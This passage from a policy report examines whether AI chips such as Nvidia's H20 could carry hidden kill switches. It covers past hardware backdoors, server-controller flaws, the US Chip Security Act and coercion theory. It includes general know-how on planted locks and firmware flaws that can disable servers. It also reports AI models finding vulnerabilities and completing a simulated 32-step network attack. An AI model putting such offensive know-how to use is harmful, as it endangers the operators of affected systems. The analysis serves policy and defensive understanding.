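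Microsemi at first said it could neither confirm nor deny the finding, according to Scientific American's *A Hacker-Ready Chip*. SecurityWeek reported that the company later insisted there was "no designed feature" for getting around the user's security, and that the test mode worked only with the customer's own passcode. In a follow-up that June, Errata Security (2012) suggested that both sides could be right, because the chip might have several levels of protection and customers might not have known about the highest one. But Errata Security also said Microsemi had avoided the main point, which was that the researchers had read back the configuration after the company had assured customers that nobody could. Skorobogatov wrote that the company eventually confirmed the function was a factory test interface.

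The debugging explanation is more convincing, but a test interface that opens with a secret key is still a backdoor for a customer who never agreed to it. An investigation of the H20 could easily end the same way. Chinese engineers might find an undocumented function, Nvidia might call it a test feature, and nobody outside the company could establish what its designers intended.

The Actel function would have been an awkward kill switch because an attacker needed access to the debugging port, which normally meant connecting equipment to the device. Someone who had captured a drone or could get into a factory might manage that, but an official in Washington could not use it to stop a server in Shanghai.

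### The locked trains in Poland

A clearer case of a hidden lock comes from Polish railways. In 2022 an independent workshop called SPS was overhauling trains that the Polish manufacturer Newag had built for a regional operator in Lower Silesia. When SPS finished, the trains wouldn't move, and the mechanics could find nothing wrong with them. SPS then hired three members of Dragon Sector, a Polish group of security researchers.

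The researchers copied the software from the trains' control computers, worked out what the machine code did, and compared trains that ran with trains that didn't. They found several conditions that would immobilise a train. One was standing still for too long, as happens during an overhaul. Some versions contained the coordinates of competing workshops and locked a train that spent ten days at one of them. Others reacted to a replacement part with an unfamiliar serial number. One train would report a false compressor fault from a particular date in November 2021. They also found an undocumented sequence of button presses that unlocked some of the trains.

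Newag denied installing the locks, suggested that someone else might have tampered with the software, and sued the researchers and SPS. But the researchers presented detailed technical evidence in public at the end of 2023, which China's regulator has not done for the H20.

The trains' own clocks, satellite positioning and part numbers triggered these locks without any outside command, so cutting off the trains' communications would not have protected them. The locks also looked like ordinary breakdowns. SPS looked for them only because several trains had failed in its own workshop, and a buyer of AI chips might likewise start looking only after the first shutdown.

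A lock in a GPU would probably be harder to find than one in the trains, and even harder to remove. Dragon Sector could read the trains' software and compare different versions of it. Even if engineers found a lock in Nvidia's firmware, they couldn't delete it, because the root of trust would reject the altered version. They would need an older, clean release that the chip still accepted, or a way to prevent the trigger condition from occurring.

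### Flaws that nobody planted

An attacker doesn't need a hidden switch if an accidental flaw lets them disable the machine. Servers have many such flaws, and their makers regularly publish fixes. The most worrying are in management controllers, which can restart a server and replace its firmware.

In March 2025 the American security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, management software from the company AMI that many server makers use. The flaw let an attacker take over the controller without a password. Eclypsium said the attacker could then install malicious firmware, make the server restart endlessly, or damage its components, possibly by raising their voltage. One of the affected machines was a Hewlett Packard Enterprise server that holds eight Nvidia H100s or H200s. In June the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of flaws that attackers were known to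 be using.

Attackers have disabled servers through their management controllers before. In 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz found malicious software in the controllers of Hewlett Packard Enterprise servers. The software repeatedly wiped the servers' disks and blocked firmware updates while showing them as installed. Reinstalling the operating system did not remove it, because the controller is a separate computer.

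Nvidia's own products have had weaknesses too. In early 2025 the company disclosed two flaws in servers with eight Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H20. One could let an administrator of the server's management controller take over a second controller on the GPU board. The other could let someone renting a GPU make it stop working. That July the security company Wiz showed that a malicious customer could escape from Nvidia's container software, which is meant to separate customers on a shared machine, and take control of the whole server.

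The damage these flaws could do varies widely. A GPU in a bad state may need only a restart, while a controller with ruined firmware may need a new circuit board. In most cases the AI chip itself would survive, so the owner would lose the use of it only for days or weeks. If thousands of servers failed together, repairs could take much longer, especially if the spare boards came from the country responsible.

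Isolation works better against accidental flaws than against timers, because an attacker usually needs a connection to the management network or an account on the machine to exploit a flaw. But operators of isolated servers often install fixes late because they consider the machines safe, so an attacker who gets in through an infected laptop or with an insider's help may find old flaws still unfixed.

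### AI systems that find flaws first

Finding a new flaw used to take a skilled person weeks or months, and turning it into a working attack could take just as long. AI systems made both much faster in 2026. In January, the developers of OpenSSL, an encryption library that many servers and management controllers use, fixed 12 flaws, all found by an AI system from the security company AISLE.

In April the American AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it. Anthropic also tested whether its models could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Its previous model succeeded twice in several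 hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had also found flaws in programs without their source code, by reconstructing their logic from machine code. Some of these flaws could be used to take down servers remotely, and others were in smartphone firmware. Drivers and management software for AI servers are also mostly closed-source, but anyone can download them or copy them from a purchased machine. Anthropic's published examples did not include an attack on AI chip firmware, but there is little reason to think that the model could not find flaws there too.

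Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether Mythos Preview could use flaws to move through a network. The model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed it. The simulation had no human defenders, so a well-guarded Chinese data centre would be a harder target.

Anthropic gave access to the model to a group of companies, including Nvidia, rather than to the public, so that they could fix their products first. It said it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials. A government with early access to such a model could instead buy the same kind of servers as its rival, have the model search their software for flaws, and keep the results secret. It would not need Nvidia's cooperation, a legal order or a change to any chip, and Nvidia could still truthfully deny having built a kill switch.

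Secret flaws are less dependable than a planted switch because someone else may find and fix them. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 secret flaws and the attacks built on them, and found that they lasted almost seven years on average. AI will probably shorten that, since software makers can also use it to find flaws. But AI also makes it easy to collect many flaws. Suppose that half of the remaining flaws are fixed each year. A single flaw then has a 25% chance of lasting two years. With ten independent flaws, the chance that at least one lasts that long is 1 − 0.75^10, or about 94%.

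The attacker would still have to get into the rival's network, know which software versions it runs, and keep its access hidden. China could also search the same software with its own AI systems and fix or avoid any flaws it found. The leading state's advantage would therefore depend on how far ahead its models were and how quickly Chinese operators installed fixes.

Using the flaws would also put American data centres at risk, because they run the same Nvidia drivers and many of the same makes of server. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to report a flaw to the manufacturer or keep it for spying and attacks. If it keeps one that works against Nvidia servers in China, American servers with the same flaw stay vulnerable to anyone else who finds it.

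## What US bills would require, and what they rule out

In May 2025 Bill Foster, the Democratic congressman whom Chinese state media later cited against Nvidia, told Reuters that he planned to introduce a bill on exported AI chips. It would give the Commerce Department six months to write rules for tracking the chips, to confirm that each was where its export licence allowed, and for stopping chips from starting if they were not properly licensed. The start-up lock would be a kill switch, though a publicly disclosed one meant for smuggled chips.

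Congress has since worked on a related bill, the Chip Security Act. Its sponsors kept the aim of detecting diversion, the movement of exported chips to users or countries that the export rules don't allow, but called for a study of the start-up lock instead. By June 2026, the House sponsor had proposed a version that dropped the study and included a clause about kill switches.

### The bills of May 2025

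Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the Senate on 8 May. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, sponsored a nearly identical House bill of the same name, with Foster as a co-sponsor. The Senate bill differs mainly in giving the Defense Secretary a part in the later studies.

Either bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks on advanced AI chips before anyone exports them, moves them between foreign countries or transfers them within one. Neither bill specifies a method. The checks only have to use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law.

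Neither bill mentions Foster's start-up lock by name, but Commerce would have to study further mechanisms within a year, including "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. Preventing a chip from starting or halving its speed would both fit that description. The study would also cover workload verification, which means checking what kind of calculation a chip is doing. For each method, officials would have to estimate the cost, the effect on the chip's performance, the risk of new security flaws and the cost of defeating it.

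If Commerce had judged a mechanism appropriate, it would have had to require that mechanism on exported chips within two years of finishing the study. A start-up lock could therefore have become compulsory about three years after the bill passed, without another vote in Congress. Commerce could also have considered mechanisms to serve any national security or foreign policy objective it thought appropriate, a much broader purpose than catching smugglers.

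These texts were before Congress when China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia that July. The regulator cited unnamed experts on remote shutdown, but it could have made a stronger case by quoting the passage about modifying functionality. Even so, the bills gave it little reason to worry about the H20s already in Chinese data centres. The requirements would apply only when someone exported or transferred a chip, so they wouldn't affect an H20 that stayed with its owner. The bills also defined the chips they covered by export classification, and they probably didn't cover the H20, because Nvidia had designed it to stay within the performance limits.

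The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 recommended that the Commerce Department and two White House offices work with industry to explore using location verification to make sure that advanced chips were not in "countries of concern". The recommendation did not require anything of chip makers and did not mention disabling chips.

### How the bill had changed by June 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026. The revised bill's main requirement, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gave Commerce a year instead of 180 days. The committee also expanded the definition of a chip security mechanism, the bill's term for whatever an exporter uses to guard against diversion, to include on-site audits.

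In late June, Huizenga filed another version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an amendment to the annual defence bill. It differs a good deal from the previous year's bills.

| | House and Senate bills, May 2025 | Defence-bill amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a chip security mechanism | A security mechanism that uses software, firmware or hardware, or a physical one | The same, with examples: on-site audits, periodic assurances from trusted companies, and timed messages to a landmark server |
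| Main requirement | Location verification on every covered chip | A mechanism that can reliably verify whether a chip has been illegally diverted |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year, with a report to Congress after 210 days and draft rules after 270 |
| Reporting diversion or tampering | Licence holders must promptly report credible information about either | Commerce may require a report when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has not been diverted, including when there is evidence of tampering |
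| Study of further mechanisms | Within one year; includes workload verification and changes to the function of illicit chips | Within two years, then annually for three; mentions neither |
| Result of the study | Commerce must require any mechanism it finds appropriate | Commerce may require one |
| Kill-switch clause | None | Says the law does not direct Commerce to require one |

Under the 2025 bills, every covered chip needed location verification. The most important change for a foreign buyer is that, under the amendment, the chip might not have to do anything, because inspectors could visit the data centre instead. An American cloud company could also vouch for its own chips if it kept them under continuous control and satisfied Commerce that it had. The amendment calls the company's statement an attestation, a term also used for the unrelated signed messages that chips produce.

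The Commerce Department could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It might demand timed messages from rental companies in Malaysia, where officials worry about smuggling, and accept periodic assurances from an American firm in Germany. It would also have to work out how to apply the rules in countries whose laws restrict the export of data. China has such laws, and a Chinese data centre might need official permission to send regular reports on its hardware to an American server.

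The amendment covers exports to any foreign country, so it would also apply to chips sold lawfully to China. An H200 bound for ByteDance would need some kind of mechanism, though what that mechanism would check is less clear. The amendment is about illegal diversion to "destinations of concern", which include every country under a US arms embargo. China is one of those countries, so a licensed H200 there would already be in a destination of concern. Commerce would presumably want to know whether the approved buyer still had the chip.

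Huizenga's new version also let Commerce require less. The committee's text required mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable". The amendment required them only to the extent that they matched the department's own recommendations, which had to be affordable and protect American technological leadership. Commerce could waive the requirements altogether if, among other conditions, it found that they unduly burdened American competitiveness. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative justification.

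If the president signed the amendment into law on 31 December 2026, the report would be due in late July 2027, the draft rules in late September and the final rule by the end of that year. Commerce would then have until the end of 2028 to finish its first study of improvements and up to two more years to require any of them. Rehman, who supports the bill's aims, thinks these periods are far too long and assumes that pressure from the chip industry extended them. Rehman also points out that audits only have to be "periodic". Unless inspectors arrive at random or at very short notice, the operator can rearrange the evidence beforehand. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the word "periodic" is in the text, and the dummy servers in the Super Micro case show how a smuggler might use advance notice of an inspection.

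### The kill-switch clause

The passage about kill switches is among the "rules of construction", which tell officials and courts how to read a law. Under this rule, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary [of Commerce] to" require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that would "meaningfully undermine" its cybersecurity.

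The June 2026 amendment includes a clause under which the law should not be read as instructing the Secretary to require a kill switch. Neither of the May 2025 bills has this clause. It leaves open whether the Secretary could require a kill switch for other reasons or under other powers, although supporters have described it as a prohibition.

Commerce's export control bureau, BIS, already attaches conditions to export licences under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, such as the laboratory tests for H200s bound for China. If BIS approved a stronger chip for China on condition that the chip carried an expiring licence, the clause would not obviously prevent this, because the condition would rest on the 2018 act. Under another item in the same list, the amendment does not direct the Secretary to limit the department's other enforcement powers.

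The amendment itself has a narrower gap. The clause concerns what the law *directs* Commerce to do, but another passage says Commerce *may* require improved mechanisms after its later studies, which can cover any method the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. An official could argue that the law permitted a lock chosen this way but did not direct it. The argument is strained, since Congress would hardly single out kill switches just to leave them to an official's discretion, but the wording does not exclude it.

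A company that objected would also have trouble in court, because the amendment adopts a section of the 2018 act that exempts export control decisions from the usual process for challenging federal agencies' rules. Nvidia could still complain to Congress, which would probably be more effective.

The clause applies only to what Commerce requires. It wouldn't cover a lock that Nvidia added for its own commercial reasons, or an intelligence agency tampering with a shipment, so it would give almost no protection to Chinese officials who fear a secret switch. They could take more comfort from another item in the list, which says that the amendment does not mandate location checks that need physical changes to a chip. A lock strong enough to hold against a determined government would probably need new hardware, which this bill wouldn't require.

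The clause shows how much the sponsors' position had changed. In May 2025, Foster wanted rules to keep unlicensed chips from starting. Thirteen months later, Huizenga, his partner on the bill, filed a version specifying that it did not call for kill switches. Reber's attack on such controls and the Chinese summons both came between those dates, and either could have made the sponsors more cautious.

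### Smuggling and wider exports

The supporters' main argument is that BIS can't see where chips go. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress told Reuters that the bureau had no idea which exported chips to investigate first, and that location checks would let it separate chips that had very likely stayed put from those needing a closer look. Foster said in the same article that there were credible reports of large-scale smuggling, some of them not yet public. Two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations also told Reuters that the company already tracked AI chips across its own data centres for security.

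Google's example is weaker evidence than it seems, because Google owns the chips, the buildings and the network, while a smuggler would refuse to cooperate. Refusal would still help investigators, because they can start with the chips that never reply.

Supporters also argue that better checks would allow more exports. Both 2025 bills say that detecting smuggling could make export controls more flexible and bring larger, faster shipments to America's partners. The bills would have Commerce recommend which countries might get easier access to chips with approved mechanisms, and the June amendment keeps this provision. This is a weak promise, because Commerce could recommend nothing, and nobody would have to follow any recommendations it made. Buyers would bear the burden of the checks from the start, before any easing of the controls, which might never happen.

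### Objections from industry and security specialists

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

Calling location verification "untested" is fair if it refers to a compulsory worldwide system. Researchers have located individual servers by timing messages, but nobody has published a trial on thousands of chips whose owners were trying to cheat. "Infeasible" is harder to defend, because Nvidia already runs Fleet Intelligence and the June amendment would accept an audit where timed messages didn't work. The objection is stronger against the 2025 bills, which allowed only 180 days and offered no alternative to location verification.

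Security specialists also worry that a compulsory mechanism could give attackers a way in. Reber made a similar argument against kill switches. A location check is much less dangerous than a kill switch, because someone who took control of it could report false locations but could not stop the chips. It would still add software to machines that hold valuable AI models and require them to answer messages from outside. The fear has a recent precedent. In 2024 American officials disclosed that Chinese hackers had broken into US telephone companies and copied information that the companies had gathered for court-ordered surveillance.

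Every version of the bill lets Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of each exported AI chip. That record would be another target for spies, because anyone who stole it would learn where America's allies have their computing power and who uses it. The June amendment requires Commerce to prioritize reducing cybersecurity risks, but only in the passage about later improvements. For the first set of mechanisms, it relies on expert consultation and on the rule that the law does not require anything that meaningfully weakens a chip's security.

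### What Foster said about Nvidia

Foster disputed the claim of infeasibility in an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026. He said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could meet the bill's requirements. Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Chip Tracking* (2026), which summarises the interview, quotes Foster as saying that their reaction to technical safeguards was "yeah, of course we can do this", and that they "never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

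This is one politician's memory of unrecorded conversations about his own bill, so it is weak evidence on its own, but it fits what Nvidia did next. In May 2025 the company still said publicly that it could not track its products after selling them. Less than three weeks after Foster's interview appeared, Nvidia announced that Fleet Intelligence would be compulsory for rental companies outside the United States.

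Newsroom America reports that the conversations Foster described concerned the tracking measures in the Chip Security Act, and that by then the bill's sponsors had moved away from his start-up lock. Nothing in the reported remarks supports reading "of course we can do this" as an admission about kill switches, though someone in Beijing might read it that way.

### The defence bill and the hearings of December 2026

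The bill's best chance of becoming law soon is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year. Sponsors of smaller bills often try to attach them to it because it is almost certain to pass. The House approved its version for 2027 on 22 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved its own version by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). Negotiators from both chambers then have to agree on a single text.

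Huizenga filed the June amendment, but it may not be in the House's version, because the House Rules Committee first decides which amendments get a vote. In mid-November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's version, Newsroom America reported. On 18 November Rehman described it as still under negotiation, with the final text expected in December. As of 5 December no final text seems to have appeared, and the Chip Security Act is not law. The negotiators could take the June wording, return to something closer to the committee's version, or leave the subject out. If they include it, changing "direct the Secretary to" to "permit the Secretary to" in the kill-switch clause would bring the clause much closer to a ban on kill-switch requirements under the act.

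Meanwhile Congress was questioning Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned in mid-November and returned later that month. Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that lawmakers suspect of diverting chips, and Huang's relationship with one of its former executives. On 1 December members of two House committees interviewed Huang in a closed session for about 12 hours. *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026) reports that a senior Republican said afterwards that Huang had "recanted" his earlier claim of little or no smuggling into China. Nvidia had announced its new location requirement the day before the interview, and *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (IANS, 2026) linked the announcement to the coming hearings.

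Huang repeated the admission in public on 3 December before the Senate Banking Committee, which has had Cotton's bill since May 2025. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He thought the chips were diverted after Nvidia sold them to computer makers. He also described the supply chain as complicated (PBS News, 2026, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*). He maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

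Huang's testimony helps the bill's supporters. If chips disappear two or three sales after they leave Nvidia, checks on Nvidia's own customers will miss much of the smuggling, and officials need some way to follow the chips. Huang also told the senators that not all customers or countries would necessarily accept Fleet Intelligence. A legal requirement would deal with part of that problem, because buyers who refused every approved mechanism could no longer import the chips lawfully, but it would not stop those willing to turn to smugglers or to another country's chips.

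In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) wrote that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and offered to share information with the government. He described Fleet Intelligence as a tool to "detect and prevent" smuggling and listed new posts for a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence. He did not endorse a mandate, and he mentioned neither the Chip Security Act nor kill switches.

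The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, whose department would have to write the rules, is due before the same committee on 17 December. The committee has authorised a subpoena in case he doesn't come.

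## Whether the power to disable chips would give real leverage

Lutnick wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. His remark rests on an old idea that a country gains power over another by selling it things it can't easily replace. A secret kill switch would seem to add to that power because it could stop chips that China already owns, but it is much better suited to harming a rival than to making it do something.

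### Dependence as a source of power

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the theory in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He had studied how Nazi Germany traded with smaller countries in south-eastern Europe. Germany bought their farm products on generous terms, and by 1938 it took more than half of Bulgaria's exports. Bulgaria could not have found other buyers quickly, so it had good reason to avoid a quarrel with Germany.

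Hirschman called this the influence effect. Its strength depends on how much the weaker partner gains from the trade, how much it would suffer in adjusting if the trade stopped, and how soon it could find another trading partner. He also described a supply effect, in which a country uses trade to secure the goods it would need in a conflict. Barry Eichengreen, an economist writing on interest.co.nz, sees both effects today. He thinks America's large market and technological lead give it leverage, and he counts the push for self-sufficiency in semiconductors as an example of the supply effect.

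Hirschman's theory applies less well to AI chips than to coal or grain, because chips last for years. A country that loses its coal supplier runs short within weeks. If Washington banned all chip sales to China tomorrow, the H20s already in Chinese data centres would keep working, and China would feel the loss mainly as slower growth. A kill switch would remove that delay by disabling chips China already has.

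### Watching and cutting off

Hirschman focused mostly on pairs of countries. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, looked at networks in which most traffic passes through a few hubs. Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgium-based service that banks use to send each other payment instructions. By 2016 it linked some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and a bank could hardly do international business without it.

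A state with authority over such a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. The United States and its allies have done both with SWIFT. The US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records after the September 2001 attacks to trace terrorist funds, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012.

In the chip trade, Fleet Intelligence lets Nvidia, and potentially American officials, monitor chips, while export licences let Washington cut buyers off. Under the theory, a state can use this kind of power only if it has legal or physical authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can use it. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States could collect information from internet companies but had no institutions for shutting other countries out of the internet.

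Washington has authority over Nvidia, though it needs Taiwan's help with the factories and Dutch help with the machines inside them. BIS can routinely refuse an export licence, but no agency routinely orders a company to sign firmware that shuts down a customer's machines. In 2016 the FBI asked a court to make Apple write software to help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in, so the courts never settled how far such an order could go. A president might have stronger powers in wartime. In peacetime, Nvidia could fight the order in public, which would alert Beijing to the plan.

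Some scholars doubt that hubs give lasting power. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye expected such imbalances to shrink as other countries filled the gaps, and Nye thought that states with entangled economies would hesitate to launch attacks that might also hurt themselves. Farrell and Newman answer that hubs, such as CUDA, tend to entrench themselves in the short to medium term because each user has a reason to stay where the others are. But they exclude ordinary commodities with many suppliers from this argument, and they note that Germany responded to Britain's control of undersea cables before the First World War by working on wireless. A country that strongly fears being cut off can therefore leave a hub even if most other users stay for a long time.

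### Why a secret switch makes a poor threat

To coerce China, Washington would have to pair a demand with the threat to use the switch. In *The Logic of Coercion in Cyberspace*, Borghard and Lonergan (2017) tested cyberattacks against four classic requirements for coercion, which Passchier (2020) lists as communication, credibility, costs and benefits, and reassurance. The target has to know what the other side wants and what will happen if it refuses. It must believe the threat and expect to be worse off if it refuses than if it gives in. It also has to believe that giving in will end the threat.

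A hidden switch is hard to use as a threat. If American officials told Beijing that they could stop its AI chips, Chinese operators would immediately start disconnecting servers, freezing updates and searching for the trigger. If the officials gave no details, Beijing might think they were bluffing. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) compares this problem to the plot of *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a device to deter an American attack but doesn't tell the Americans about it.

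A real example is the American navy's ability to track Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s. The navy kept it secret because the Soviets could have made their submarines quieter if they had known about it. A spy ring later gave the secret away, the Soviets responded, and the United States took years to recover part of the ability.

However, Green and Long argue in their later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, that during a long peacetime rivalry a state may gain more by revealing a capability than by hiding it. They expect a state to reveal one when it has other ways to get the same result, or when the rival will probably be slow to respond. In 1983, for example, the United States released intercepted Soviet air-defence conversations to prove that Moscow was lying about a Korean airliner it had shot down. Other methods could replace the interception, and the Soviet air-defence bureaucracy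 was likely to resist changing its procedures.

By that reasoning, Washington would keep a chip switch secret, because the switch would be hard to replace and China would respond quickly if it found out, at least in its most sensitive data centres. A trojan built into the circuits complicates this, because nobody can patch silicon. But China could still block an outside command by isolating the chips from outside networks. A trojan on a timer would need no command, but Washington could not call it off in return for a concession, so Beijing would have no reason to give in.

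Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, suggests showing a secret weapon's effect while concealing the technical details. Washington might, for instance, disable one unimportant Chinese cluster without explaining how. This would be more convincing than a statement, but it would give Chinese engineers disabled machines to study. Holmes adds that a weapon kept too secret may fail because nobody has practised with it. A switch that worked on test chips in an American laboratory might do nothing in a Chinese server with different firmware.

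*Swaggering in Cyberspace* (Neuman and Poznansky, 2016) proposes that a state privately tell its rival about a flaw in the rival's systems, in enough detail to fix it, to signal that it holds others. The disclosure shows that the state can find such flaws and cares enough to sacrifice one. This works only for a state with many flaws in reserve, and revealing one may expose others that can be exploited the same way. The approach suits accidental flaws in server software better than a single built-in kill switch. AI has made such software flaws easier to find, so giving one up would now be weaker evidence of a government's determination, though it would still be some evidence of its reserves.

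Scholars disagree about how well cyber coercion works. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Coercion and Cyberspace* describes cyberspace as offering advantages for offensive action but also hindering its success. Borghard and Lonergan concluded that cyberattacks have limited power to coerce by themselves and are more useful alongside other pressure. Sharp (2017), in *On Cyber Coercion*, is more optimistic and draws on the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. Hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea wiped the company's computers, leaked its emails and demanded that it withdraw a comedy about killing Kim Jong Un. Sony cancelled the film's wide cinema release but soon released it online and in some cinemas. But threats of violence against cinemas also played a large part, and a film studio is a much easier target than the Chinese government.

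*Are We Asking Too Much of Cyber?* (Lonergan and Poznansky, 2023) fairly defends cyber tools by noting that sanctions and bombing usually fail to coerce as well. Leaders use imperfect tools because the alternatives have greater drawbacks. The poor odds of successful coercion are therefore weak evidence that Washington would never try to use a chip switch this way, but better evidence that China would probably refuse US demands, especially over something it cares about as much as Taiwan.

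### Threatening to withhold a licence

An openly disclosed licence lock would be a much better threat, because both governments would know it existed and what it did. Washington could warn China by renewing a batch of expiring licences a week late, or by slowing chips instead of stopping them. If China met the demand, the next licences would be issued and the chips would work again, and Washington could make the same threat the following year.

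Repeated use would weaken the threat, because every late renewal would give Chinese companies another reason to switch to other chips. The lock also has to be in the chips before anyone can threaten to use it, and China would be unlikely to accept such chips for anything important while it had an alternative.

A hidden switch suits a single act of sabotage and would work best without any warning or demand. Its owner would want to save it for the start of a war, or for a moment when a Chinese AI project seemed close to a dangerous advantage. After it was used, China would isolate or scrap any chips that still worked, and buyers in other countries would check their own chips.

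Before anyone used it, the switch would be a latent option, a means of harm that a state holds in reserve and that may influence others by existing. Suspicion alone led Chinese officials to discourage purchases of the H20, without any proof that the chip contained a switch. But Washington had no control over that reaction, which worked against Lutnick's aim of selling more chips. Washington also can't easily bargain with a power that Nvidia publicly says does not exist.

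### What a shutdown would cost

A simple model gives a sense of scale. The share of a country's compute that a shutdown would remove is:

loss = foreign share × reachable share × share affected

The foreign share is the fraction of the country's compute that runs on chips from the other side. The reachable share is the fraction of those chips that the attacker's command, update or timer would reach. The share affected is the fraction of the reachable chips that would stop working. The inputs below are illustrative, except for the foreign share of 60%, which is close to a rough estimate for China.

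| Situation | Foreign share | Reachable share | Share affected | Compute lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 60% | 50% | 80% | 24% |
| Owners suspect a switch and isolate their chips | 60% | 10% | 80% | 4.8% |
| Owners replace half of the foreign chips | 30% | 50% | 80% | 12% |

Suspicion reduces the loss here by four-fifths, more than any other factor, even if no one finds a switch. It can also work much faster than replacing chips. A government that tried to gain leverage by hinting at its power to disable chips could therefore lose most of that leverage.

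The length of the outage matters as much as its size. If 24% of China's compute went down for three months, China would lose 24% × 3/12 = 6% of a year's compute. If repairs started at once and proceeded evenly over the three months, it would lose 3%. If the chips were physically ruined and took a year to replace, it would lose the full 24%. In the suspicious case, it would lose 1.2% from a three-month outage.

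Damage to a single project could be much more severe than the national average. Suppose a company trains its best model on a single cluster of Nvidia chips, all of them reachable. It would lose 80% of the cluster, and training would probably stop until staff rebuilt the system around the surviving chips. The government could then give the company other firms' machines, which would shift the loss to less important work. If those machines used Huawei chips, however, the engineers would first have to move their code away from CUDA.

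A loss of this kind seems unlikely to change Chinese policy. Six per cent of a year's compute is about three weeks of work. Losing that would be a costly nuisance in an ordinary trade dispute, but it could matter a great deal in the last weeks of a close race or in a war that depended on AI systems.

### How much of China's compute is foreign

Nvidia's hold on the Chinese market has weakened quickly. Jensen Huang said it had about 95% of the market before the export controls, according to *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). In 2025, Nvidia supplied 55% of the about 4 million AI chips that buyers in China received, and Chinese makers supplied 41%, according to figures from the market research firm IDC cited by Tom's Hardware. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia's share was 34% and Huawei's 28%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches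 28%* (2026). China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) reports that Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips in those six months, 44% fewer than a year earlier.

These figures are shares of the number of new chips, but the model's input should be the foreign share of all installed compute. That share is probably higher, because older chips, most of them Nvidia's, are still running, and market figures may miss many smuggled chips. Chips also differ enormously in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* divides a chip's peak operations per second by the H100's, and warns that the result ignores memory and software.

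*Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025. That would be about a third of the country's total compute, which implies a total of roughly 2 million. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of an H100, according to Epoch AI. If all 1.65 million Chinese chips delivered in 2025 had matched it, they would have added 825,000 H100-equivalents, or about 41% of the 2 million. Most were probably weaker, which would lower the domestic share, but chips from earlier years would raise it. A reasonable estimate of the foreign share at the end of 2025 is therefore around 60%, though it could easily be 15 points higher or lower.

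The share has probably fallen since then. If it were 45% and the model's other numbers stayed the same, the loss would be 18%. The most advanced projects are likely to be more exposed than average, because Nvidia's chips still dominate the training of leading models in China, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026).

How much compute an attacker could reach also depends on smuggled chips, which make up more than half of the foreign compute in Epoch AI's median estimate. Most are presumably the same models that Nvidia sells to American and European customers, so they would not contain a trojan built only into chips designed for China, such as the H20. But they do need drivers, so a malicious update might reach them. A reachable share of 50% is therefore a high estimate for a switch built into the circuits and more plausible for a software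 attack.

Washington does not need a hidden switch for the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Those chips sit in places like Malaysia, and the remote access rule already lets Washington put legal pressure on the operators.

### Damage that looks like ordinary faults

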